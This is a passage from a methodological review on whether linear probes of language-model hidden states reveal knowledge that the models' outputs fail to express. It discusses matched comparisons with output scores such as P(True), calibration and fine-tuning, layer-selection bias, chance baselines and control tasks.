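P(a|q) also differs from the probe in its input. The model computes the probability of an answer's first token before any of the answer is in its input, while the probe uses a hidden state from the end of the answer. The model also computes P(True) after the answer, so P(True) is the external score that best matches the probe's input.

For the probe, Gekhman and colleagues used text in which the model seems to have just given the answer, whereas P(True) needs a prompt that presents the answer and asks whether it is correct. In early experiments, a probe trained on hidden states from the P(True) prompt performed about as well, so the difference in format probably explains little of the gap.

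Matching the input made a large difference to the results. P(True), the best external score in all twelve settings, accounts for Llama's small relative gap of 14%. For Llama, the probe's lead over the other two scores was considerably larger. Llama's outputs express much of its internal knowledge when it is asked to check an answer instead of producing one. Without P(True), a researcher would have wrongly concluded that much of that knowledge stays unexpressed.

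P(True) has its own distortions, starting with the labels. It depends on the difference between the logits of two tokens, here "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect:

P(True) = σ(logit of A − logit of B)

If a model favours the letter A by the same amount c for every candidate, the difference rises by c for each one and their order stays the same. This constant bias hurts accuracy until someone moves the threshold, but it doesn't affect K. Label bias distorts a ranking only if it varies between candidates.

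Arbitrary letters are also risky because the larger models that Villuri and colleagues tested sometimes gave the higher margin to the wrong verdict when letters replaced YES and NO. *Inside-Out* uses letters in its prompt too. P(True) was the best external score there, so it can't have been consistently reversed, but some confusion about the letters could still have lowered its K. Running the prompt again with the letters swapped and averaging the two logit differences would show whether it did. P(True) also ignores every reply other than the two letters. If the model is more likely to write "Yes" or begin an explanation, the score is the ratio of two tiny probabilities.

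Prompt wording can damage the ranking itself, which no threshold can repair. Villuri and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model had a margin AUC of 0.887 under their usual chat prompt, but only 0.60 under the plain text format they used for the version without instruction tuning. If the probe had kept its AUC of 0.964, the prompt change alone would have widened the gap from 0.08 to 0.36. Their 4-billion-parameter model had a margin AUC of 0.981 under the same plain format, so this problem may mostly affect small models. Gekhman and colleagues used a single P(True) prompt for each model, so it is unclear how much a better one would have narrowed their gaps.

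A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This may be the only practical score for models that give users text but no probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried asking for a probability and for ratings on several scales, the finest from 1 to 100, but dropped the method because it performed poorly. They note that stated scores have proved useful mostly in reasoning tasks.

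Ties may be part of the problem, since K counts them as losses. If a model only ever answers 8, 9 or 10, equally often and regardless of the truth, a third of all pairs tie and K is 0.33. A random score without ties would get 0.5. If output probabilities are available, averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, makes ties rare. For example, a model that would say 8 with probability 0.5, 9 with 0.3 and 10 with 0.2 gets a score of 8.7.

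### One better output removes a gap

A single probe can support a claim of hidden knowledge by outperforming every output score tested, but the claim fails if another output score matches the probe. Adding output scores to the comparison can shrink the gap between a fixed probe and the best output score, but cannot widen it. Apart from sampling error, the measured gap is therefore an upper limit on the probe's lead over all possible output scores. How close it is to the true lead depends on how thoroughly the researcher searched for better output scores.

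If we compare the best possible reader of the activations with the best possible reader of the output, the first can never do worse than the second. Suppose a hidden state takes one of three values, all equally common, and the candidate answer is correct in 90% of cases with the first value, 30% with the second and 10% with the third. Someone who sees the value should call the answer correct only for the first, and is right 83% of the time. Now suppose the logit margin is the same for the first two values. Someone who sees only the margin should call the answer correct for both, and is right 70% of the time. If the model says YES to everything, its reply carries no information, and the best strategy for someone who sees only the reply is to always call the answer incorrect, which is right 57% of the time.

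The best predictor that uses the hidden state can't do worse than the best predictor that uses only the margin, because anyone with the hidden state can compute the margin and apply the same strategy to it. Villuri and colleagues base their version of this argument on a 1953 result by the statistician David Blackwell.

Another reason an unrestricted reader is uninformative is that it could supply the knowledge itself. If the activations preserve the text of the question, a powerful enough reader could reconstruct it and look up the answer in its own encyclopedia. It would then get a K of 1 even for a model that knew nothing.

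For these reasons researchers restrict the reader, usually to a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state. This reduces its built-in advantage but doesn't remove it. A linear probe on the final hidden state could use the same weights as the YES–NO margin, so the best linear probe there can't rank worse than the margin. The size of the remaining advantage is still informative. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, valid and invalid conclusions lay 1.72 standard deviations apart along the model's own output direction and 2.28 apart along the probe's. In the 4-billion-parameter model, both separations were 3.74, so choosing other weights gained nothing.

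P(a|q) for an answer of several tokens combines probabilities from several positions, while a linear probe uses only one, so the probe is not guaranteed to match it. The probe is also not guaranteed to match P(True), which comes from a different prompt. The probes that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA lost to P(True) on other datasets. Because a restricted probe can lose to these scores, it is worth reporting when it beats them.

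### Answers after extended reasoning

Many recent models can write out long reasoning before they answer. The final answer is still an output, but the hidden states that produce it result from far more computation than those a probe reads after a short prompt.

In verification tasks, the extra computation can close the gap. When Villuri and colleagues let the 0.6-billion-parameter model reason for up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy on the logic items rose from 0.500 to 0.902. The probe's accuracy was 0.898, a difference of about five items in 1,200. The model had no labelled examples, while the probe had about 1,160 in each round. The model also did better than the margin with a repaired threshold, which reached only 0.810, so reasoning must have done more than move the threshold. However, a proof can be worked through on paper, so the model may have derived the verdict while reasoning. In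 that case, the similar accuracies don't show that the output expressed the knowledge the probe had detected.

Reasoning should help less with recalling a fact, because there is usually nothing to derive. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can run with reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from the same four relations as *Inside-Out* and another 1,000 from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of k. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't gain more than simple ones, though there were fewer than about 100 multi-step questions.

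To see why reasoning helped, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy was 0.206 without reasoning and 0.262 with this filler. On the EntityQuestions sample, the filler lifted it from 0.457 to 0.554. Printing the sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the model uses the additional tokens for computation. The filler never matched real reasoning, and much of the remaining gain came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. When the researchers gave it a short list of those facts, excluding any that revealed the answer, it recovered most of the gain with reasoning switched off. This process can also mislead a model, since reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

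Reasoning complicates a matched comparison, because an output that comes after 2,000 tokens of reasoning has had more computation than the hidden states a probe reads from a short prompt. One way to equalise them is to train a second probe on hidden states taken after the same reasoning. How well a model reasons also depends on its prompt and training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did not reason their best by default when recalling facts, and that further training improved them. Training the output raises a separate question of fairness, which the next section covers.

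### Facts that surface only in some contexts

The asymmetry suggests that some apparently hidden facts may only need a better prompt. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for such facts in 13 models using only the models' outputs. This let them include commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose hidden states outsiders can't read. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

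Their test for whether a model has encoded a fact recreates the setting in which the model probably learned it. The model receives the article's text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In a second version, a question replaces the last sentence. The model answers each version eight times without reasoning, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right in at least one version. The test for whether a fact is known is stricter. Without the article, the model must get more than half the answers right on each of four questions. Two are different phrasings of where Oasis first played, and two are different phrasings of who first played at the Boardwalk.

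By this standard, the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third. With reasoning, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Among models built for extended reasoning, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and no more than 20% of those that weren't encoded. This difference supports the view that thinking mostly helps a model reach facts it has stored, since guessing or general reasoning should have helped with both groups.

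However, the two tests have different passing rules, and that difference alone creates a gap. Suppose a model passes any single test with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It passes at least one of the two encoding tests 99% of the time but all four knowledge tests only 66% of the time. This 33-point gap is about as large as the reported shortfall, even though the model handles every prompt equally well. Results for the same fact are surely correlated, so the real effect is smaller. Calderon and colleagues also report that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions, which follow the order of the article, and 74% on reverse questions, so a shortfall remains in either direction.

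The recovery figures use the same four-question rule with and without thinking, which makes them a better comparison. However, they start from facts that failed the first time, some of them narrowly. A question the model answers correctly half the time passes in about 36% of runs, since it needs at least five right answers out of eight. Some facts would therefore change status in a second run even without thinking, and a repeat run would measure how many. The low recovery among facts that weren't encoded suggests that chance is not the main cause of recovery.

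Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. If any output counts as expression, a fact that the model states after thinking was never hidden, because the user supplied only the question. A fact that appears only after 100 words of the source article is harder to classify as hidden or expressed, because those words add information that the question doesn't contain. The definition in *Inside-Out* allows for different phrasings of a question but not for added passages. The model has stored such a fact, but an ordinary question may still fail to elicit it.

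The study has no internal scores, so it can't show whether a probe would still beat the output after reasoning. A researcher could test this on an open model that can switch reasoning on and off. On one candidate set, they could compute K for P(True) and for a probe, both without reasoning and after it. If the probe's lead without reasoning disappeared once P(True) came after reasoning, the model would have needed reasoning to express the knowledge, and the knowledge would not count as hidden.

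## Giving both scores the same training and tuning

A linear probe must be trained on labelled answers before it can score anything. An external score can be used without training, so researchers often write one prompt, check that the replies look sensible and read off the probabilities. If the probe then does better, part of its lead may come from the labels, which might also have improved the external score if they had been used to tune it.

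### How Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe

The probe in the Volvo example learned from 2,000 questions, 500 for each of the four relations. Gekhman and colleagues took them from the training portion of EntityQuestions and removed any that also appeared in the test set. For marriage, they also made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, because a training question about one spouse gives away the answer to a test question about the other.

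They kept only questions for which the model's greedy answer matched the gold answer exactly, and used that answer as the correct example. To get a wrong answer, they sampled 200 more answers at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely answers more common, and picked one that the judge had rejected. Pairing gold answers with invented wrong ones would have been easier, but models usually assign invented answers low probability, so a probe trained on them might learn to detect improbable text instead of errors.

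Each model had 4,000 labelled answers. The researchers trained one probe per layer and kept the layer that did best on the development set, which had 189 to 198 questions depending on the model. Training on 1,000 questions gave nearly the same performance as training on 2,000, so more labels of this kind would probably not have helped.

The external scores got none of this. The P(True) prompt contains no worked examples, and the researchers say they did not optimise the prompt that asks the models for answers. They also did not use the development questions to choose between prompts. A fitted threshold wouldn't have changed K, but a better prompt or some training might have. They could have tried both with the labels they already had. For instance, they could have compared 30 wordings of the P(True) prompt, about as many as Llama 3 8B has layers, on the development questions.

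### Many labelled examples against none

Liu and colleagues raised this problem in 2023, noting that their probes' better accuracy "might not seem surprising" when the probes had many training examples and the output had none. The models they tested, GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021), were trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so a single untuned prompt was a particularly weak way to question them.

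They used three datasets. BoolQ has yes–no questions taken from search queries, SciQ has science exam questions, which the researchers cut down to one right and one wrong option, and CREAK has true and false claims. The output chose whichever of the two replies it made more probable. The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's final hidden state, trained on each dataset's own training questions. These are the accuracies in per cent:

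| Dataset and model | Output | Probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT-2 XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | 1.1 |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 0.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-2 XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 2.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 4.5 |
| CREAK, GPT-2 XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | 12.4 |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 20.6 |

The probe's average lead is 7.0 points, but without CREAK it is only about 2.3. On CREAK the output is barely more accurate than chance, as it would be if the model called nearly every claim true. The study reports no AUC, so we can't tell how much of the 20.6-point gap a new threshold would close. The researchers tried several prompt formats and saw no striking change, but thought better prompts probably exist, especially for CREAK. A bias towards answering "true" could also explain why the confident disagreements they label deception were common only on this dataset.

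Their main explanation for the probe's lead is better calibration, a closer match between confidence and the share of right answers. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated on all three datasets, while its output was reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two. Better calibration raises accuracy only when it changes which answer scores higher. If the output gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for a group of claims of which only 40% are true, it answers "true" and gets 40% right. A calibrated score would rate "true" at 0.4, choose "false" and get 60% right. But calibration can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J's probe led by 4.5 points on SciQ, where the output was reasonably calibrated.

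Training on labels also improves calibration. Logistic regression adjusts its constant until the average predicted probability on the training examples equals the share of them that are correct. The output had no such adjustment. The same pattern appears in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), where a model's output was on average 74.5% confident and 44.7% accurate, while a probe of its hidden states, this time a small neural network, was 52% confident and 50.3% accurate.

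Probes aren't always calibrated, though. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that judge medical statements, in 16 combinations of language model and language style. Their average calibration error was 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and a constant to labelled data, cut it to 0.135. The best threshold for one model's probe ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A probe may therefore need its threshold refitted when the test text differs from the training text, just as an output score does when the prompt changes.

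### Different questions right

Liu and colleagues found that on BoolQ and SciQ, questions that only the output got right were nearly as common as questions that only the probe got right. This would be unlikely if the output simply expressed less of what the probe detects, because the probe should then be right on nearly every question the output gets right.

They then combined the two by averaging their probabilities:

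combined score = λ × probe probability + (1 − λ) × output probability

The weight λ was chosen using 500 validation examples per dataset. On SciQ, the combination of probe and output reached 90.5% for GPT-J, against 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the output alone. For GPT-2 XL it reached 79.7%, nearly a point above the probe. On BoolQ and CREAK, the combination beat GPT-J's probe by only 0.2 and 0.3 points, and it didn't beat GPT-2 XL's probe on either.

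The SciQ result means that the output contained information that the probe didn't capture. Liu and colleagues infer that the hidden states encode some of it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. The information may instead have been in hidden states the probe didn't use. The probability of a multi-token answer depends on the state before each of its tokens, and the probe used only the last state.

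### Fine-tuning the output

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, continuing its training on correct question–answer pairs, and compared the fine-tuned model's output with the probe on the original model. The third row below is derived from the differences they report.

| GPT-2 XL | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, no training | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| Probe on the original model | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
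| Output after fine-tuning | 61.2 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| Probe's lead over the untrained output | +1.1 | +2.7 | +12.4 |
| Probe's lead over the fine-tuned output | +1.7 | −6.9 | −4.0 |

The probe's largest lead, 12.4 points over the untrained output, becomes a deficit of 4.0 points against the fine-tuned output. Comparing the probe only with the untrained output would suggest that GPT-2 XL has much more knowledge of these claims than it expresses, but comparing it only with the fine-tuned output would reverse that conclusion.

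Neither reading is reliable. The probe has one weight for each of the 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL's hidden state, plus a constant. Fine-tuning can adjust about 1.5 billion weights, so it may teach the model things it didn't know or couldn't work out before. The comparison therefore replaces the probe's advantage with a much larger one for the output. A probe trained on the fine-tuned model would have shown whether its hidden states still held more knowledge than its output expressed, but the study doesn't report one. Fine-tuning can also fail, as it did on BoolQ, where the tuned output did slightly worse than the untuned one.

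### Calibrating the output on the probe's examples

A more even comparison gives the output a small amount of training on the same examples as the probe. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, did this with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In each question, the model sees a marked point or shape in one image and must say which of four labelled candidates in a second image corresponds to it, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

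Zhang first chose an answer format on development data, requiring that nearly all the probability go to the letters A to D. The output score is a logistic regression on the log probabilities of those four letters. The internal score is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the position where the model gives its answer, compressed to 256 numbers. Zhang trained both on the same development questions, usually 1,000, and tested them on 1,000 separate questions. For the internal score, Zhang also used five-fold cross-validation on the development questions to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights.

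The two scores therefore share labels and test questions, and the probe uses only the position the model answers from. The probe still has more capacity. With four possible answers, the regression on the output effectively has 15 free parameters, while the probe's has 771 and a choice of layers.

| Model | Task | Probe minus calibrated output, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Identical squiggles | +21.3 | 17.9 to 24.6 |
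| Qwen3-VL-8B | Identical nameable shapes | +19.0 | 14.8 to 23.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Same point in two photographs (HPatches) | +2.6 | 0.6 to 4.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Same part on two different objects (SPair-71k) | −2.7 | −6.1 to 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Identical squiggles | +6.0 | 2.2 to 9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Identical nameable shapes | −0.2 | −5.0 to 4.4 |

On the photographs, the gap was small even before calibration, and calibration changed the output's accuracy by at most 2.6 points in any of the six models. On SPair-71k, the probe scored 5.9 points below the calibrated output for InternVL3.5-8B and 5.3 points below it for Gemma-3-12B. Calibration removed a small gap for the 2-billion-parameter model on nameable shapes. But for the 8-billion-parameter model on both synthetic tasks, the output's four probabilities seem to lack most of the information the probe found. Apart from the 2-billion-parameter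 model, all the other models had gaps of 15 to 25 points on squiggles.

Zhang argues that the 20-point gap isn't just due to the probe's extra capacity, because the same kind of probe, fitted in the same way, would then have won on every task. That rules out a general advantage, but a more flexible method of reading the output, using the probabilities of thousands of tokens instead of four letters, might still have closed part of the gap on the shapes.

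Zhang also tested whether the model uses the signal the probe detects. Removing it from the hidden state, or making it two or four times as strong, changed the output's accuracy on squiggles by at most 0.1 points. The signal barely reaches the output, so calibrating the output by rescaling it couldn't have recovered the signal.

Fine-tuning gave a different result on the photographs. Zhang trained small additions to the attention weights of Qwen3-VL-8B on 2,000 labelled SPair-71k questions, and accuracy rose from 43.0% to about 79%. The probe had found no hidden answer at the answer position on this task. A readout taken directly at the marked points and candidates did 16 points better than that probe, so the images' hidden states held some of the information. Training must have changed how the model compares the two images, so the 36-point improvement would be a poor measure of what the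 original model knew but didn't express.

### A ladder of equal budgets

These studies suggest comparing the scores several times, with more help for the output each time.

| Step | What the researcher does for the output | What a remaining gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Uses one plain prompt | Very little if the probe had labels |
| One fitted threshold | Moves the cut-off | The cause isn't just a lean towards one reply |
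| A few worked examples | Puts labelled answers in the prompt | The model didn't merely misunderstand the task |
| Trained output layer | Learns new weights for the final hidden state | An earlier layer or another position holds information that the final state lacks or encodes differently |
| Full fine-tuning | Updates the whole model | Training on these labels didn't bring the information out |

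When no labels are available, the matching internal score is one that also needs no labels, such as contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that assigns a claim and its negation opposite truth values. Comparing a trained probe with an output score that has had no training or tuning can still help someone decide whether to build a probe. It measures the combined benefit of labels and access to the activations, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

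The fitted threshold closed most of the apparent gap for the 0.6-billion-parameter model of Villuri and colleagues, and four worked examples did about as well. The threshold improves only accuracy, but worked examples could also raise K because they can do things a threshold can't, such as making clear that "A" means correct.

However, the comparison is still unequal if the output gets four labeled examples and the probe gets four thousand. To match the labels exactly, a researcher would have to train the probe on the same four answers, and a probe with thousands of weights would almost certainly do badly. Plotting both scores against the number of labels would be more informative, since the output would probably score higher with few labels and the probe might catch up as the number grows. Gekhman and colleagues compared 1,000 with 2,000 questions, which gives two points for the probe and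 none for the output.

Training a new output layer for a two-way decision is the same as fitting a linear probe on the final hidden state. Liu and colleagues' probe reads the last layer, so it beats the model's output largely because its weights are newly trained, and a retrained output layer would probably have matched it. Such a layer reads hidden states, so it isn't an external score, but including it separates two explanations of a gap. If a probe at layer 18 beats a trained final layer, the later layers have probably lost some of the information or put it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. If they tie, the information reached the final layer, but the model's original output weights didn't use it.

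Full fine-tuning is the hardest result to interpret because it changes the model and can damage knowledge as well as reveal it. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on new facts made a model give wrong answers about facts it had known. Training only on questions the model already answers correctly, as in their probe's training set, should reduce that risk. One could use that set to fine-tune the model's A-or-B verdict in the P(True) prompt, compute K on the test questions, and then train a fresh probe on the tuned model. If the fresh probe still scored much higher than the tuned verdict, it would be hard to attribute the gap to missing labels.

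### Choosing the best layer

Tuning can also favour the probe by luck. Suppose every layer of a model with 32 layers would give a probe a true accuracy of 80%. On a finite test some layers score above 80% and some below, and the highest of the 32 will almost always be above. A researcher who reports that highest score has overstated the probe's accuracy by about

m × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − r)

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of test items, r is the correlation between different layers' errors, and m is the average of the largest of 32 draws from a standard bell curve, about 2.07. Neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, so r is usually high.

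| Test items | Best layer's score if errors are unrelated | If r = 0.8 | If r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 85.9% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 | 82.6% | 81.2% | 80.6% |

An output score with the same true accuracy of 80% and nothing to choose between would average 80%. With 200 items and r = 0.8, the researcher would report a gap of 2.6 points that doesn't exist, about the size of the average lead on BoolQ and SciQ in Liu and colleagues' table. (They used the last layer throughout, so their gaps don't have this problem.)

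Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, estimated how much picking the best layer inflates scores in published work. Those scores measure how well hidden states separate prompts that look like tests from prompts that look like ordinary use, not whether a model knows a fact, but the same arithmetic applies. Each score is the best layer's distance from an AUC of 0.5. Across 15 models, picking the best layer would produce a median of 30% of that distance by chance. At that rate, 0.06 of an AUC of 0.70 would be due to chance.

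The best layer also shifted when Noël resampled the test items for another study's models. Its position ranged over a median of 26% of the network's depth, and up to 83%. One highest score is therefore not enough evidence that knowledge sits at a particular layer.

Choosing a readout's layer on the test set can have little effect when there is enough data. When Zhang did this instead of using the development set, the readout's score changed by at most 1.8 points, and every interval included zero. A change of 1.8 points would hardly matter for a gap of 20 points, but it could account for most of a gap of 2 or 3.

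Choosing the layer on a separate development set, as Gekhman and colleagues did, keeps the test items out of the choice. Using fewer than 200 questions may lead to a slightly worse layer, which would lower the probe's test score and make their gap between internal and expressed scores a little smaller.

When there is too little data for a separate validation set, researchers can choose the probe's layer by nested cross-validation. They split the questions into, for example, five folds and set one aside. They use a second round of cross-validation on the other four to compare probes at every layer, then refit the probe at the best layer on all four folds and score it once on the fold they set aside. They repeat this for each fold and average the five scores. With 32 layers and five folds in each round, this takes 805 logistic regressions, which is quick because the model has to produce its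 hidden states only once. All the answers to one question must stay in the same fold, or a probe could be trained on one answer and tested on another answer to the same question. Villuri and colleagues chose their layer this way and kept each proof structure in a single fold.

The same rule must apply to the external score. If a researcher tries 30 prompts and reports the one that did best on the test, luck inflates the external score and the gap looks too small. Gekhman and colleagues take the best of three external scores after seeing the test results, which in principle favours the external side slightly. This made little difference, because P(True) was the best of the three in all twelve settings and they would almost certainly have chosen it on the development questions too.

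A rule that counts shared keywords accepts answers partly for their appearance, so anything correlated with appearance, including a hidden state, will predict the label. Testing on new proof structures doesn't expose the problem, since the keyword rule works the same way for every structure. When two judges replaced the rule, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. At least 65% of the answers the keyword rule had accepted were therefore wrong by the judges' strict standard.

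## Chance levels and baselines without internal access

Random scoring gives a K of about 0.5, so a K of 0.60 is only a little better than guessing. Naming the right spouse for 60% of people would be an extremely good result, because a random name is almost never right. Interpreting a gap between two results therefore requires knowing what each method would score with no information. For a trained probe, that score is usually higher than random guessing would give.

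### What guessing gets

A score that orders candidates at random ranks the correct answer above the incorrect one in half of all correct–incorrect pairs, on average. K is an average over such pairs, so its expected value is 0.5 for any number of candidates, and the same is true of AUC. Setting K to 0 for questions with no correct sample lowers this chance level, as an earlier section showed. If the task is instead to pick one answer, and c of the n candidates are correct, a random pick is right with probability c/n, or 1/n when there is a single correct answer.

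K* usually has a much lower chance level than K because it requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one. The Volvo B58 question has two correct and four wrong candidates. The correct answers can take two of the six ranks in 15 ways, all equally likely under random scoring. Only one of these puts both correct answers on top, so the chance level is 1/15. For n candidates of which c are correct, it is 1/C(n, c), where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c ranks out of n.

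| Measure | What guessing gets | On the six Volvo B58 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| K or AUC | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Judging each answer correct or incorrect | 0.5, or the share of the commoner label if the guesser always gives that label | 0.5 or 0.67 |
| Picking one answer | c/n | 0.33 |
| K* | 1/C(n, c) | 0.07 |
| Writing an answer freely | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A result on one question is weak evidence. K is 0.625 or higher in six of the 15 arrangements, so a random score would match or beat P(True) on this question 40% of the time, and it would match the probe's perfect ranking one time in 15. Averages over many questions vary much less. If all 430 of Llama's manufacturer questions had the same numbers of correct and incorrect candidates as this one, a random score's average K would almost always fall between 0.47 and 0.53.

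Adding wrong candidates lowers K* even if the score itself stays just as good. With one correct answer, K* is 1 exactly when that answer ranks first. The idealised score from the TruthfulQA example, whose true and false answers lie 1.93 standard deviations apart, therefore gives these averages:

| Wrong candidates | K | K* | K* of a random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
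| 99 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

When the number of candidates varies between questions, the chance level varies too, so researchers have to compute it for each question and then average. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* does this for probes that pick the best answer from a group. The chance level was 0.28, so the weakest probe's score of 0.40 is modest.

The same calculation applies to the most surprising finding of Gekhman and colleagues. Among the questions for which the model never sampled a right answer, the probe ranked the added gold answer above every wrong one about one time in eight. A random score would do as well if each question had only seven wrong candidates. But on the spouse questions, the judge rejected 311,324 answers over roughly 1,400 questions, or about 220 per question. With that many wrong answers, a random score would succeed less than 0.5%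 of the time. Some questions have far fewer wrong candidates and therefore a much higher chance level, so an exact figure would require the count for every question. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the probe's success rate.

The baselines for two measures can also differ by as much as their scores. In the TruthfulQA comparison by Li and colleagues, the probe's accuracy in judging answers was 53 points higher than LLaMA 7B's in writing them. The benchmark has 4.1 false answers for every 3.2 true ones, so if the held-out pairs had the same mix, a probe that called every answer false would have been right about 56% of the time. Random free-form answers would almost never be both true and informative, so the baselines would be about 56 points apart, which is more than the difference between the two results.

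### What a probe can learn from its labels

The right baseline for a probe is what one could predict without the model's internals, not random guessing. A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so it may do well by memorising something about them or picking up clues in the wording, even if the language model doesn't know the fact.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the standard check for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 labels. For the control task, they drew one label at random for each distinct word and used that label wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can solve it only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real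 task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural network is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the meaningless one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking the network restored much of the selectivity, but dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes at the time, did not.

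Hewitt and Liang also trained probes on an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two layers, so nearly all the accuracy was available without training the network. The probe on ELMo's second layer was much more selective than the one on the untrained network (31.4 against 20.6), which Hewitt and Liang take to mean that it relied less on recognising individual words.

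*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because their ideal solver is a pure memoriser that guesses the most frequent label for new words, which is a poor model of real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, although the study's other tests had suggested that the method was highly selective. The study attributes this contradiction to the assumption that success on a random task reflects only the probe, when the representations may also contribute. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly one can encode the labels given the representations, and reports that such probes need no tuning for selectivity.

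For factual questions, the right control depends on what a probe could memorise. If no test question or answer appears in training, a probe trained on random labels will have an AUC of about 0.5, so subtracting its score adds no information. But a company or a record label can be the answer to many questions. The filters that Gekhman and colleagues applied to their training questions would still let "Volvo" be a correct answer in both training and test. A suitable control would give each distinct answer a random label that stays the same across questions. If a probe trained on these labels scored well above 0.5 on new questions with answers it saw in training, recognising answers could account for part of the K of a probe trained on the real labels.

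A control can also target one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning restore a model's success when researchers insert them elsewhere. States from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels among the states at each position. The probes' average advantage over the shuffled control was 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for another. For K, the equivalent would be shuffling the labels among each question's candidates.

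High selectivity is not enough to show that a representation encodes correctness, although the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that it indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property in question. If correct answers in a dataset tend to be longer, a probe that uses length would easily pass a control task because it has memorised nothing, yet anyone could measure length without access to the model's internals.

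### What the text gives away

Villuri and colleagues therefore argue that a probe of correctness should have to beat predictions made without internal access, and not just a shuffled task. To demonstrate this, they had models write their own conclusions to the logic problems instead of judging supplied ones. From each answer, they computed ten features describing its length, its format and whether it looks complete. They then compared a predictor using only these features with probes on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, and tested both on kinds of problems that were not in the training data.

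| Labels for correctness | Ten visible features, AUC | Probes, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two language-model judges, strict (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two language-model judges, lenient (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the features with the hidden states didn't help, because one can often recognize a wrong answer by its form. These models tend to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions.

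The keyword labels also depend partly on how an answer looks, because the rule counts shared keywords. Anything correlated with an answer's appearance, including a hidden state, will therefore predict the label. Testing on new problems doesn't expose this, since the rule works the same way on them. When two judges replaced the rule, the share of answers counted as correct under the strict standard fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers the rule had accepted were wrong.

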